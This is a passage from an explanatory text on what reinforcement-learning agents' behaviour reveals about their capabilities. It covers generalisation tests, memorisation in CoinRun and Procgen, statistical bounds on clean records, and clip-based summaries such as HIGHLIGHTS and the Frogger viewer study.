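# What an Agent's Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning Tasks Shows About Its Capabilities and Limitations

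## Capability, performance and training in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the *agent*, learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn reward. Whatever the agent acts on, such as a video game, a robot's surroundings or a simulated warehouse, is its *environment*. Researchers mostly judge a trained agent by watching it act and counting its successes. From this record they want to infer what the agent can do, including in situations nobody has tried. How reliable that inference is depends a good deal on how the agent learned.

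### One small maze

An agent is in a maze with grey walls and one exit. It always starts on the same square at the south end. A junction is three moves north of the start. From there, the west passage takes four more moves to reach the exit and the east passage takes nine. One run through the maze is an *episode*, which ends when the agent reaches the exit or after 50 moves.

A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, here the agent's square, the layout and colour of the walls, and the location of the exit. An *action* is a move of one square. The *reward* is a number that the environment returns after each action, here 1 for moving onto the exit and 0 for every other move. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state.

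The *return* is the total reward the agent collects in an episode, often with later rewards counted for less. If r₀ is the reward for the first move, r₁ for the second and so on, the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, an agent that takes the west route receives its reward on the seventh move, for a return of 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. On the east route it receives the reward on the twelfth move, for a return of about 0.31. Without the discount, both routes would have a return of 1, so the return would not favour the shorter one. Training aims to find a policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, which is how *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, defines the agent's goal.

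Many agents also learn *value estimates*, which are predictions of the return they will get from a state. At the junction, an accurate estimate would be about 0.73 for an agent that turns west and 0.43 for one that turns east. In one widely used class of methods, the agent has an estimate for every available action and takes the action with the highest estimate. An outside observer can also use value estimates by comparing them with what then happens. For example, if an agent predicts 0.73 and then wanders until time runs out, the observer can measure how wrong the prediction was.

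*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes learning as a cycle in which the agent observes the state, acts, and then observes the next state and the reward. The learning algorithm uses that experience to adjust the policy or the estimates. In the maze, the agent's early moves are close to random. Eventually it happens to leave through the west passage, and the estimates along that route go up. The agent then takes the route more often, which gives it more experience of the same squares, and soon it hardly ever enters the east passage.

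The agent's policy determines which data the agent learns from, and training shapes the policy only through the situations the agent meets. This is not a defect for the training task itself. *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) points out that good actions in the states along the best route are enough to get the maximum return, so effort spent learning to act well elsewhere would be wasted. But a neural network policy outputs an action for any state, including a corner of the east passage or a maze with blue walls, and rewards may never have corrected its output for such states.

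### What makes training narrow

An agent's *training distribution* is the range of tasks and starting situations it trained on, and how often each occurred. The maze agent's is very narrow, with one layout, one starting square and one wall colour. Researchers who study generalisation usually train an agent on one fixed set of tasks and test it on another. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats the drop in performance from the training set to the test set as a measure of how well the agent generalises.

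A distribution can be narrow because it contains only one game, one start or a few layouts. It can also be narrow even when it contains many layouts. For example, if a green lamp always hangs over the exit in a thousand different mazes, "go to the exit" and "go to the lamp" produce the same behaviour in all of them. A *shortcut* is a cue or rule, such as "go to the lamp", that works in training but isn't what the task was meant to require.

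Weltevrede and colleagues built a small example of this, a cross-shaped grid with the goal in the centre and extra passages connecting the tips of neighbouring arms. In each of four training tasks, the agent started in a different place against a different background colour. Along the best routes, each colour always corresponded to the same correct move, so a policy could get the maximum reward by mapping colours to directions and ignoring position. An agent trained mainly on those routes with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, did not generalise to a new background colour.

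The researchers then began each episode with an exploration phase that ignored rewards, and the learning agent took over from wherever that phase ended. The agent now saw each colour in many positions, so colour no longer predicted the right move. In runs with 100 random seeds, this version did generalise to colours it had never met. The colour rule and the position rule produce identical moves on the four original routes, so an observer could not have worked out which rule the agent had learned by watching it there.

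Other work tries to widen the training distribution by generating data for new contexts. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) starts from a single training context, estimates how the environment's dynamics and rewards would change if the context shifted slightly, and uses those estimates to generate extra training data. This helps with tasks similar to the training task, but it would not obviously help with a cue that never varies in training, because someone has to know that the cue could vary.

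### On-policy, off-policy and unreachable states

*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) classifies test states by how an agent could reach them.

An *on-policy state* is one the agent reaches by following its own policy from the usual start. In the maze, these are the squares from the start to the junction and along the west passage. An *off-policy state* is one that some policy could reach from the usual start but this agent's policy does not, such as a square halfway down the east passage. An *unreachable state* is a valid state that no policy could reach from the usual start, so a tester has to create it. The junction with blue walls is an example, because no move changes a wall's colour.

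A state can also be unreachable because of its position alone. In Witty and colleagues' example grid, every move takes the agent one column to the right, so it cannot reach the upper left corner from its starting position, though it could still reach the goal if placed there. The definition also requires a state to be valid, meaning that the environment's rules determine what happens next from it. A screen of random pixels is not a valid state, so failing on one should not count against an agent.

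Witty and colleagues call an agent good on a class of states only if its value estimates are close to the returns it actually gets and those returns are close to the best possible. They call success on on-policy states repetition, on off-policy states interpolation, and on unreachable states extrapolation. They note that many researchers implicitly use repetition as their criterion, although it is the weakest of the three.

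An off-policy state may still be familiar to the agent, because the classes depend on its final policy and not on its history. Our agent may have spent hundreds of early episodes wandering in the east passage. Witty and colleagues describe an extreme case, an agent that only keeps a table of values with one entry per state and action. Given enough exploration, it would fill in every reachable entry correctly and pass any test of repetition or interpolation, yet few people would say it had generalised. Only unreachable states are certain, by construction, to be new to the agent, which matters most when the tester has no record of the training episodes.

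One can object that this standard is unfairly high. Weltevrede and colleagues concede that an agent could act perfectly in every reachable state and still act arbitrarily badly in unreachable ones, since nothing in training constrains its behaviour there. Witty and colleagues address this objection by testing agents in states that differ only slightly from on-policy ones, which an agent that understands the task should handle. That test seems right for claims about mastering a task, but an agent that will only ever run in the grey maze may only need to repeat what it learned there.

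### Competence and performance

Psychologists and linguists studied the difference between behaviour and ability long before there were trained agents. In the 1960s, Noam Chomsky distinguished *competence* from *performance* in language. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies the distinction to machines, where competence is what a system knows and performance is what it does. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" knows the verb but has slipped, while an English speaker who cannot follow a sentence of Mandarin lacks the knowledge. Counting errors alone does not distinguish these two kinds of failure.

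Researchers can distinguish a missing competence from an obstacle to performance by removing the suspected obstacle and testing again. Babies drop their toys as if unaware that things fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. Psychologists therefore had infants watch objects instead, and the infants stared longer at objects that floated without support than at objects resting on a surface, which showed that they expected unsupported objects to fall. A chimpanzee might fail to speak only because its vocal tract is the wrong shape, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar, which makes a missing competence the better explanation.

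Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, distinguish performance from competence without referring to what a system "knows", a term that is awkward for a maze agent. Performance is how closely behaviour matches some standard of success, and competence is the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can cheat and pass a test without the competence, or panic and fail despite having it. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) conclude in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* that a single test, passed or failed, does not establish whether a system has a capacity.

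Both errors are easy to make in the maze. Suppose the agent gets out in all 1,000 episodes. An observer may conclude that it can find its way out of mazes in general, when following one fixed route ("three moves north, then follow the west passage") would produce the same record. Now suppose a tester caps episodes at six moves to save time. The agent needs seven, so it scores zero, and an observer who does not know about the cap may wrongly conclude that it cannot get out. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) accordingly includes settings, tools and budgets among the things an evaluation has to describe.

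The cap on moves is an obstacle outside the agent. It is less clear what would count as an obstacle inside an agent when a single neural network handles perception, memory and choice. Millière and Rathkopf suggest asking whether a failure is caused by the parts that produce success or by other parts. They can point to networks trained on modular addition, where totals wrap around as on a clock face. Researchers found that such a network could already contain a general method for the sums while leftover memorised answers still lowered its test results. The network looked incompetent from the outside, and researchers had to examine its mechanism to find the general method.

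### What it would do if it tried

Performance is what an agent did on the occasions observed. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, define capability by what a model would do. On their account, a model has the capability to do X just when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". Because of the "if" clause, a model that fails only because it refused or was distracted may still have the capability. The clause also rules out flukes, such as an agent getting out of a maze by moving at random rather than by aiming for the exit.

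Harding and Sharadin say that an agent "tried" to do X when the best explanation of its behaviour is that it is directed at X. The word is in quotation marks because they do not mean an inner act of will. They propose testing whether the behaviour changes when something relevant to X changes, and stays the same when something irrelevant does. For example, moving the exit should alter the maze agent's route, but repainting the walls should not.

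They developed the test for language models and leave open what the right test would be for agents trained from scratch by reinforcement learning. A tester can ask a language model to add two numbers, but cannot ask the maze agent to do anything. The reward defined the agent's task during training, and the policy need not receive any statement of that task. The tester therefore cannot arrange for the agent to try, and has to infer whether it tried from the same moves that are the evidence of whether it can do the task.

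If the tester moves the exit into a dead end off the east passage and the agent still goes west, the test implies that its behaviour was never directed at the exit. The episode therefore does not count against its ability to reach exits. The agent may have been heading competently for the exit's old location; a later section covers agents that pursue a different goal with their skills intact. If the agent instead fails in front of blue walls, its behaviour has changed with something irrelevant, so on a strict reading it was again not trying, though most people would say it had a weakness. Harding and Sharadin offer the test as only one way of making their account concrete. They also advise caution about any ability that a model "tries" to use on only a very narrow range of occasions, which describes a narrowly trained agent fairly well.

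"Reliably" doesn't specify how often an agent must succeed or how its successes must be spread across tasks. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets a threshold on the probability of success to separate stable capability from lucky guesses, but someone still has to choose the threshold. Agents with the same average success rate can also differ greatly. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) contrasts two models that make four attempts at each of ten tasks. One solves six tasks on every attempt and never solves the other four. The other solves nine tasks on some attempts but none on all four. Both could succeed in 24 of 40 attempts, but the first has lost four tasks entirely, while the second can still solve nine, though none reliably.

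The other open question is which situations a capability claim covers. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats capability as a stable pattern across groups of similar test conditions, and a single failed item as an observation rather than a diagnosis. This still requires deciding which conditions are similar. Harding and Sharadin allow for abilities tied to a setting. For example, an appraiser who has memorised every vase an auction house will ever show him can detect forgeries there, but nowhere else. In the same sense, the maze agent can reach the exit of the grey maze. The claim that it can reach exits in general is a separate one that covers far more situations.

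An agent has a *capability* if it would reliably succeed at a task when its behaviour was directed at that task. A *limitation* is a kind of situation in which the agent reliably fails because it lacks a capability. Claims about either cover more situations than anyone will ever observe. A tester sees the agent's behaviour in only some of them, usually those most like its training, and must work out what that behaviour shows about the rest.

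## What a record of successes can and cannot establish

The maze agent succeeded in all 1,000 episodes, which shows that it gets out of its usual maze from its usual start. Wider claims require extra assumptions or episodes of a different kind.

### One record, many policies

Changing the maze agent's policy only on squares the agent never visits does not affect its behaviour from the usual start. The altered policy begins on the same square and makes the same first move, so it reaches the same second square, makes the same move there, and so on to the exit. Watching more episodes from that start therefore cannot distinguish the two policies. The argument also holds when chance plays a part, as long as both policies give every action the same probability in every on-policy state.

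Even this small maze allows many such policies. The east passage has eight squares between the junction and the exit, and the agent has four possible moves on each, so 4⁸, or 65,536, different policies take the west route and have the same perfect record. If a tester put the agent in the east passage, some of these policies would walk straight to the exit, and others would push against a wall until time ran out. The policies can also differ in mazes with blue walls or a new layout, which this count leaves out. Philosophers call it *underdetermination* when the evidence fits many hypotheses equally well.

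Training is more likely to produce some of these policies than others. Neural networks tend to treat similar states alike, so an agent that behaves sensibly in one passage may well do so in another. That is a fair reason to expect some generalisation, but it comes from what we know about neural networks, not from the thousand exits.

### Memorising and finding paths

Suppose an agent trained on ten mazes and now solves all ten every time. Perhaps it memorised ten routes, or perhaps it learned to find paths. Bayes' rule gives the effect of new evidence on the odds between two such hypotheses:

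odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the agent finds paths, divided by its probability if the agent memorised routes. Both kinds of agent always succeed on the ten training mazes, so the ratio is 1/1 = 1. Multiplying the odds by 1 leaves them unchanged, so even ten thousand more successes on those mazes would not change them.

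New mazes do separate a path-finder from a memoriser. Suppose a path-finder succeeds on a new maze with probability 0.95 and a memoriser with probability 0.2, since an old route sometimes fits. Each success then multiplies the odds in favour of path-finding by 0.95/0.2 = 4.75, and each failure multiplies them by 0.05/0.8 = 1/16. Starting from even odds, three successes bring them to about 107 to 1. If the agent also fails once, they drop to about 6.7 to 1, which means the probability that it is a path-finder is about 87%.

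These figures depend heavily on how well a memoriser would do. If the new mazes resemble the old ones so closely that a memoriser solves 60% of them, a success multiplies the odds of path-finding by only 1.58, and a failure divides them by 8. Three successes and one failure then leave odds of about 2 to 1 against path-finding. The same four results can therefore count for or against path-finding, depending on how closely the test mazes resemble the training mazes.

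Real agents do memorise on this scale. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes in which they had to collect good objects and avoid bad ones. Agents reached the best possible reward on their training mazes, however many there were. Their rewards on new mazes differed drastically, and the agents trained on ten mazes did badly on every type.

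The researchers then randomly switched objects in each training maze from good to bad or from bad to good, with a probability of up to one half, and kept the result fixed whenever that maze reappeared. At a probability of one half, an object's appearance did not predict its value, so an agent could do well only by remembering individual mazes rather than by learning a general rule. Agents with small training sets still came close to the maximum reward.

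### How much a clean record is worth

Suppose the tester has suitable episodes and the agent succeeds in all n of them. If the episodes are independent and the agent fails each one with probability f, the chance of n successes is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on f is the value at which this chance equals 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so the bound is about 3/n.

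Medicine has long used this rule for complications that have not happened yet. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons for samples above 30 patients. For an agent, 100 clean episodes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 3%, and 1,000 with a rate as high as 0.3%. Ten clean episodes are too few for the approximation, and the exact formula gives 26%.

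The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for patients of a given age or gender. A long record can therefore contain very little evidence about the situations that matter most. If only 40 of an agent's 1,000 clean episodes included a moving obstacle, the bound for those episodes is 3/40, or 7.5%.

All of this requires independent episodes, and the maze agent's episodes are not independent. Its maze is *deterministic*, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same result. If the agent also chooses its actions without any randomness, the other 999 episodes are copies of the first. The tester then knows almost for certain that the route works from that start, but has a sample size of one for any claim about mazes or starting squares in general. With n = 1, the exact formula gives an upper bound of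 95% on the failure rate.

The same problem affected the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari games long used to compare agents. Each game began in the same state and the agent's actions fully determined what followed, so a sequence of actions that scored well once would do so every time. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes an algorithm called the Brute that exploits this. It searches for a good sequence of actions and replays the best one found so far. In Space Invaders it averaged 1,432 points, against 673 for DQN, a well-known algorithm that learns to choose actions from the screen.

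They then added "sticky actions", which gave the game a 0.25 probability at every step of repeating the previous action instead of the one the agent had just chosen. The Brute's average fell to 148, while DQN's was 687. A little randomness was enough to expose a memorised sequence. Randomness is less effective against an agent that has memorised whole mazes, because the agent may know each maze well enough to get back on course after a stray move. Zhang and colleagues found that sticky actions and random starting squares did not reliably prevent or detect memorisation in their maze agents.

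### From the test to deployment

Even a large and properly independent sample only covers the kinds of situation that the tester drew from. Suppose that after deployment a share e of situations is unlike any the tester tried, and that success on the rest stays at p. If q is the unknown success rate in the new situations, then

overall success = (1 − e)p + eq

Since q can be anything from 0 to 1, overall success lies between (1 − e)p and (1 − e)p + e. With p = 0.98 and e = 0.1, that is between 0.882 and 0.982, so the agent's success rate could be up to 0.2 percentage points higher than in the tests or up to 9.8 points lower.

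The width of this interval is e. Further episodes of the old kind make the estimate of p more precise but do not narrow the interval. With p = 0.98, guaranteeing 95% success requires e, the share of new situations, to be at most about 3%. A tester cannot calculate e from the record and has to estimate it from knowledge of where the agent will run.

The lower end assumes that the agent fails in every new situation, which is usually too pessimistic. It can probably still solve a maze in a slightly darker grey, for example. But p can also drop when there are no new situations. Suppose an agent solves 99% of short mazes and 89% of long ones. If a tenth of the test mazes are long, it scores 98%. If half the mazes in deployment are long, it scores 94%, even though e is still zero.

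### Levels the agent has never seen

The obvious remedy is to keep some levels out of training and test on those. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced a video game called CoinRun for this purpose. The agent controls a character that starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a single coin at the far right. There are fixed and moving obstacles along the way, and touching one kills the character. The only reward is a fixed amount for getting the coin. An episode ends when the character dies or gets the coin, or after 1,000 steps. The agent sees a 64 by 64 pixel colour image centred on the character.

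A program called a *level generator* builds each level from a number, the seed. It picks one of three difficulties, then sets the number, length and height of the sections and how often obstacles appear. The same seed always produces the same level, so researchers can give an agent exactly 100 levels or 16,000 and test it on others from the same generator. Cobbe and colleagues did this for eight sizes of training set and for an unlimited supply of levels, with the same amount of practice each time, and repeated the experiment five times. With the stronger of their two main networks, the average percentages of levels solved included these:

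| Training levels | Solved, training levels | Solved, new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 |

The agents trained on 100 levels have the highest success rate in the table on their own training levels but the lowest on new levels, where they fail a third of the time. The gap between success on training levels and on new ones shrinks from 33 percentage points to less than one as the training set grows. Cobbe and colleagues also tested a second game, set in random mazes where the agent saw only the patch around it. There the gap was 24 points with 1,000 training mazes, and closing it took about 128,000.

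*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019), by most of the same team, extended the method to 16 games, including CoinRun, in a collection named Procgen. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. One experiment imitated the Atari setup by presenting levels in a fixed order, so that an agent reached the second level only after completing the first. In most of the games, the agents became competent on the first several levels, but shuffling the order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

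This method is still standard. For instance, the Procgen experiments in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) use the first 200 levels of each game for training and an unlimited number of later ones for testing. Newer work also examines the resulting numbers more closely. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, trained agents on eight Procgen games and compared them with an agent that pressed buttons at random on the same levels.

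In Heist, where the player collects keys to reach a locked-up gem, the trained agents solved about 29% of new levels, while an agent acting at random solved about 32%. Agents trained for longer, with a different configuration, scored 6.94 out of 10 on their training levels, compared with 3.54 for random play. On new levels they scored 3.00, compared with 3.15 for random play, so their measurable improvement was confined to the levels they had practised. A small gap between scores on training levels and new levels can also mislead, because an agent that has learned nothing scores equally badly on both.

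Keshari also found that an apparently minor test setting can decide the result. Many policies give each action a probability, and a tester can either draw an action according to those probabilities or always take the most probable one. In Miner, a digging game, the same trained networks averaged 5.93 on new levels with the first rule, about five times the random-play average of 1.17, and 0.60 with the second, about half that average. Of the eleven earlier Procgen codebases that tested on new levels, nine never set this rule explicitly at the point of evaluation. Keshari's own agents had fairly little training, so their low scores are better evidence of how to read such tests than of how well agents can play these games.

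### What the generator never varies

Held-out levels come from the same generator as the training levels, so they do not test anything that the generator keeps constant. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right, and an agent that takes the shortcut of running to the right-hand end solves the same levels as one that heads for the coin. Success is equally likely under either policy, even on new levels, which means that the likelihood ratio between them is 1. Researchers had to move the coin to tell the two policies apart, in an experiment that a later section describes.

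Generated levels also have patterns that nobody chose deliberately. Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, trained agents on generated levels and then tested them on human-designed ones. In Frogs, a version of the arcade game Frogger, the agents won 57% of new generated levels at the highest difficulty but none of their games on the five human-designed levels, which were of comparable difficulty. In Solarfox, an agent earned 63% of the maximum score on the hardest generated levels and between 45% and 76% on the human-designed ones, though this came from a single training run. Scores on new generated levels alone would not have shown which game had the more representative generator.

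Testers can at least list what a generator holds fixed. *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) sorts tests by the part of the problem they alter, such as what the agent observes or how the environment responds to its actions. Some researchers build such changes into the test set. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025), for example, tests agents on tasks outside the training distribution at a range of difficulties. A later section covers tests in which testers create individual states or alter a game's rules.

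### One agent or the algorithm behind it

A success rate can describe one trained agent or the algorithm that produced it, and the two claims need different evidence. Running the same algorithm twice produces two different agents, because the network starts from random values and early random moves affect what the agent learns from.

The CoinRun results illustrate how much agents trained by the same method can differ. Cobbe and colleagues averaged each score over 10,000 episodes. For an agent that solves 66.6% of new levels, chance in the selection of test levels should shift that average by about half a percentage point. Yet across five runs with 100 training levels, the standard deviation was 1.9 points. Most of that spread must come from differences between the agents, each of which had its own random initialization and its own set of 100 training levels. More test episodes would measure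 each agent more precisely but hardly reduce the spread.

The sample size for a claim about the algorithm is the number of training runs. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) distinguishes the standard deviation σ, which describes how much runs differ, from the 95% interval for the average, which describes how well the researchers know that average. The interval is roughly ±1.96σ/√n for n runs, or ±1.7 points for the five CoinRun runs. That interval is somewhat too narrow for so few runs, and the usual small-sample correction widens it to ±2.4.

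Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, examined how much this matters for published comparisons. Papers at the time typically reported three to ten runs. To simulate such papers, the team trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games and repeatedly drew smaller sets of runs. The median score across games varied so much that estimating it reliably took 50 to 100 runs, and one published ranking of two algorithms was probably the wrong way round. On Procgen, they estimated that several algorithms published as improvements had only a 50% to 70% chance of beating their rivals on a randomly chosen game, and that one had a 40% to 50% chance. Some papers still use small samples. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025), for example, reports held-out Procgen scores averaged over three runs.

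Averages over runs are also a poor guide to any single agent. If half of an algorithm's runs produce path-finders that solve 95% of new mazes and half produce memorisers that solve 20%, the average is 57.5%, but no agent has a success rate near that. Someone who plans to deploy a particular agent has to test that agent, however many others the algorithm could have produced.

How the agent was selected matters. Suppose that ten agents each solve 90% of new levels in the long run, and a team tests each on 50 levels and keeps the top scorer. On average, the top scorer will have solved about 96% of its levels, and the excess over 90% is luck. Machado and colleagues point out the same bias in reporting the best score from any point in training. Testing the selected agent again, on levels that were not used to select it, removes the bias.

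## What people infer from clips of an agent's play

A success rate doesn't show how an agent succeeds or how it fails. Watching the agent helps, but it is slow. A self-driving car may spend an hour in traffic, where its behaviour reveals very little, and Amir and Amir (2018) point out in *HIGHLIGHTS* that people watching long recordings may stop paying attention and miss the important moments. They propose that a program pick a few short clips for people to judge the agent from, similar to the videos sports scouts compile of a player. Scouts' videos often include only successes, but Amir and Amir want the summary to include the agent's failures too.

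People who watch such a summary see perhaps a minute of play, so a lot depends on how the program picks the clips.

### Picking moments where the choice of action matters

Amir and Amir's algorithm, also called HIGHLIGHTS, uses the agent's *action values*, its value estimates Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s and following its policy from then on. The importance of a state is the gap between the best and the worst action value there:

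I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

At the junction of the maze, turning west has a value of 0.73. Turning east has a value of 0.43 if the agent then continues down the east passage, so the junction's importance is 0.30. On the square next to the exit, stepping out has a value of 1 and stepping back has a value of 0.81, because stepping back delays the exit by two moves. That square's importance is 0.19, so a summary limited to one clip would show the junction.

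In Amir and Amir's experiments, the algorithm processed 50 games played by an agent and kept five clips of 40 states each. Whenever a new state was more important than the least important one in the collection, the algorithm replaced that state's clip with a clip of the new state and the states around it. This can produce five nearly identical clips, for example of Pac-Man escaping from a ghost. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares each new state with the most similar one in the collection and replaces only that one, so a less important but different moment can stay.

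To test the clips, Amir and Amir trained three agents to play a version of Pac-Man for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes. The agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Forty people watched summaries of two agents at a time, with the scores hidden, and chose which agent they would want to play on their behalf. They earned ten cents for each correct choice. Some summaries came from HIGHLIGHTS, some contained random clips, and some contained the first clips of the agent's play, which is roughly what people would see if they watched from the start until they ran out of time.

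The odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the opening clips, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The opening clips misled viewers most when viewers compared the best agent with the worst, which should have been the easiest comparison. The best agent took more risks early on, and some viewers expected those risks to end its game. In a second study with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS again beat random clips (odds ratio 3.1), and the diverse variant beat them by more (odds ratio 5.2). The diverse variant also clearly beat ordinary HIGHLIGHTS in the hardest comparison, between the agents with 200 and 400 episodes of training.

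Viewers' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the second study they chose much better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that people who see a short summary may think it is enough because they don't know what it leaves out.

These experiments tested whether people could tell which of two agents scores higher, which is easier than working out what an agent can and cannot do. The selection rule relies on the agent's own estimates, and this weakness matters more for the harder task. If an agent has wrongly learned nearly equal values for every action in a dangerous state, the gap there is close to zero and the summary omits that state, even though the agent may well die there. Amir and Amir acknowledge that low-quality agents may not pick out the states that people would consider important. They also note that the rule makes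 less sense when an agent has many possible actions, since the worst of them may be one it would never consider.

### Frequency, certainty and value

A large gap in action values is one reason to look at a state. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, propose several others, which they compute from records the agent keeps while it plays. The records include how often the agent visited each state, how often it took each action there, and which state came next.

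The simplest measure is the number of visits to a state, n(s). The most visited states show the agent's typical behaviour. The least visited may be states the agent has little experience of, or states so bad for it that it learned to avoid them.

Another measure captures how settled the agent's choice of action is. If p(a) is the share of visits on which the agent took action a, and N is the number of available actions, then the *evenness* of its choices is

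evenness = −Σ p(a) ln p(a) / ln N

Evenness is 0 if the agent always takes the same action and 1 if it takes every action equally often. Suppose an agent with four possible moves goes north on 70% of its visits to a state and in each of the other directions on 10%. The sum is 0.7 × 0.357 + 3 × 0.1 × 2.303, or about 0.94. Dividing by ln 4, which is 1.386, gives an evenness of 0.68. Sequeira and Gervasio call states with low evenness certain and states with high evenness uncertain.

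Sequeira and Gervasio calculated these shares from training and testing together so that the measure would pick up situations that were hard to learn. A viewer who takes a clip of an "uncertain" state as evidence of present indecision may therefore be wrong. Suppose an agent tried all four moves equally often on its first 100 visits to a state and then went north on each of the next 300. North now has a share of 325/400, or 81%, and the evenness is 0.50, even though the agent no longer varies its choice.

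The next measure uses the value of a state, V(s), which is the highest action value in that state. A state is a *local maximum* if no state the agent has moved to directly from it has a higher value, and a *local minimum* if none has a lower value. On the maze agent's usual route, the starting square is a minimum and the square next to the exit is a maximum. Maxima tend to show what the agent has learned to pursue, and minima show the situations it would do best to leave.

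A sequence connects a minimum to a maximum. A search algorithm starts from a minimum and looks for the most likely path to each maximum. The likelihood of each step depends on how often the agent takes that action and how often the action leads to the next state. The algorithm then multiplies each path's likelihood by the value of the maximum at its end and picks the path with the highest product. For example, it would prefer a path with a likelihood of 0.6 to a maximum worth 2,000 (a product of 1,200) over a path with a likelihood of 0.2 to a maximum worth 5,000 (a product of 1,000). The resulting clip shows the agent getting from a bad situation to a good one.

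Visit counts and evenness don't depend on the agent's value estimates, so they can pick out a state that the agent has badly misjudged. The maxima, minima and sequences do depend on those estimates, so they can miss such a state, as HIGHLIGHTS can. Sequeira and Gervasio worked with agents that store their values in a table; a later section covers such measures for agents with deep neural networks.

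### Three Frogger agents with known faults

Testing whether viewers can recognise an agent's strengths and weaknesses requires agents whose strengths and weaknesses are already known, so Sequeira and Gervasio built three for a version of the arcade game Frogger. The player moves a frog from the bottom of the screen across a road full of cars, over a strip of grass, and then across a river on floating logs to reach a row of lilypads at the top. When two frogs have reached lilypads, the next level begins with faster cars and logs. The player has three lives and loses one if a car hits the frog, if the frog ends up in the water or drifts off the screen on a log, or if a level takes 100 moves.

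The agents perceive only what lies in each of the four directions, such as a car, a log, water or nothing. They receive a reward of 5,000 for reaching a lilypad, −200 for each death, a further penalty for losing the last life and −1 for each move.

The *optimized* agent has settings that its designers tuned for high scores. It detects cars up to 60 pixels away (one and a half frog jumps) in its own lane and up to 40 pixels away in the lanes above and below.

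The *high-vision* agent notices cars at 140 and 120 pixels. This range is less useful than it sounds because the agent perceives only a car's direction, not its distance. It therefore can't distinguish a distant car from one that is about to hit the frog.

The *fear-water* agent sees as well as the optimized one but receives −10,000 for dying in the river, a penalty twice the size of the reward for a lilypad. Its value estimates also start at 0 instead of 5,000. High starting values encourage an agent to take actions it has rarely tried, so this agent is less likely to explore and come across a lilypad by accident.

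Each agent trained for 2,000 games and then played another 2,000 as a test, with a limit of 300 moves per game.

| Agent | Mean level reached | Lives lost in river | Lives lost to cars | Lives lost to move limit | Total lives lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized | 4.6 | 2,395 | 1,051 | 14 | 3,460 |
| High-vision | 2.0 | 411 | 888 | 3,027 | 4,326 |
| Fear-water | 1.0 | 0 | 3,604 | 2,396 | 6,000 |

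The high-vision agent lost the fewest lives to cars, but it crossed the road so cautiously that the move limit caused 70% of its lost lives. The fear-water agent crossed the road but did not jump onto the logs, and it never reached a lilypad. It stayed near the river's edge until a car hit it or its moves ran out.

The river column shows that a count of failures can be very misleading. The best agent lost 2,395 lives there because it crossed the river thousands of times, while the worst agent stayed out of the river and lost none. A fair comparison would need the number of deaths per attempted crossing, but the fear-water agent made almost no attempts.

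### What viewers made of the clips

Sequeira and Gervasio recruited 82 people online and excluded five who had failed most of a quiz on the rules or rushed through the survey, leaving 77. They made 11 kinds of summary. Six contained four clips of one type: maxima, minima, or certain, uncertain, frequent or infrequent states. Three mixed opposite types, with two clips of each. One contained a clip of every type, and one showed a single sequence from a minimum to a maximum. Clips other than that sequence lasted about five seconds.

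Each person saw six kinds of summary, each showing all three agents side by side. The instructions described the agents as players, and the researchers wanted people to believe they were watching humans. Viewers marked the regions of the screen where each player normally spent the most time and those where the player needed practice. They then rated, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed that the player could reach advanced levels and that the player needed help to improve.

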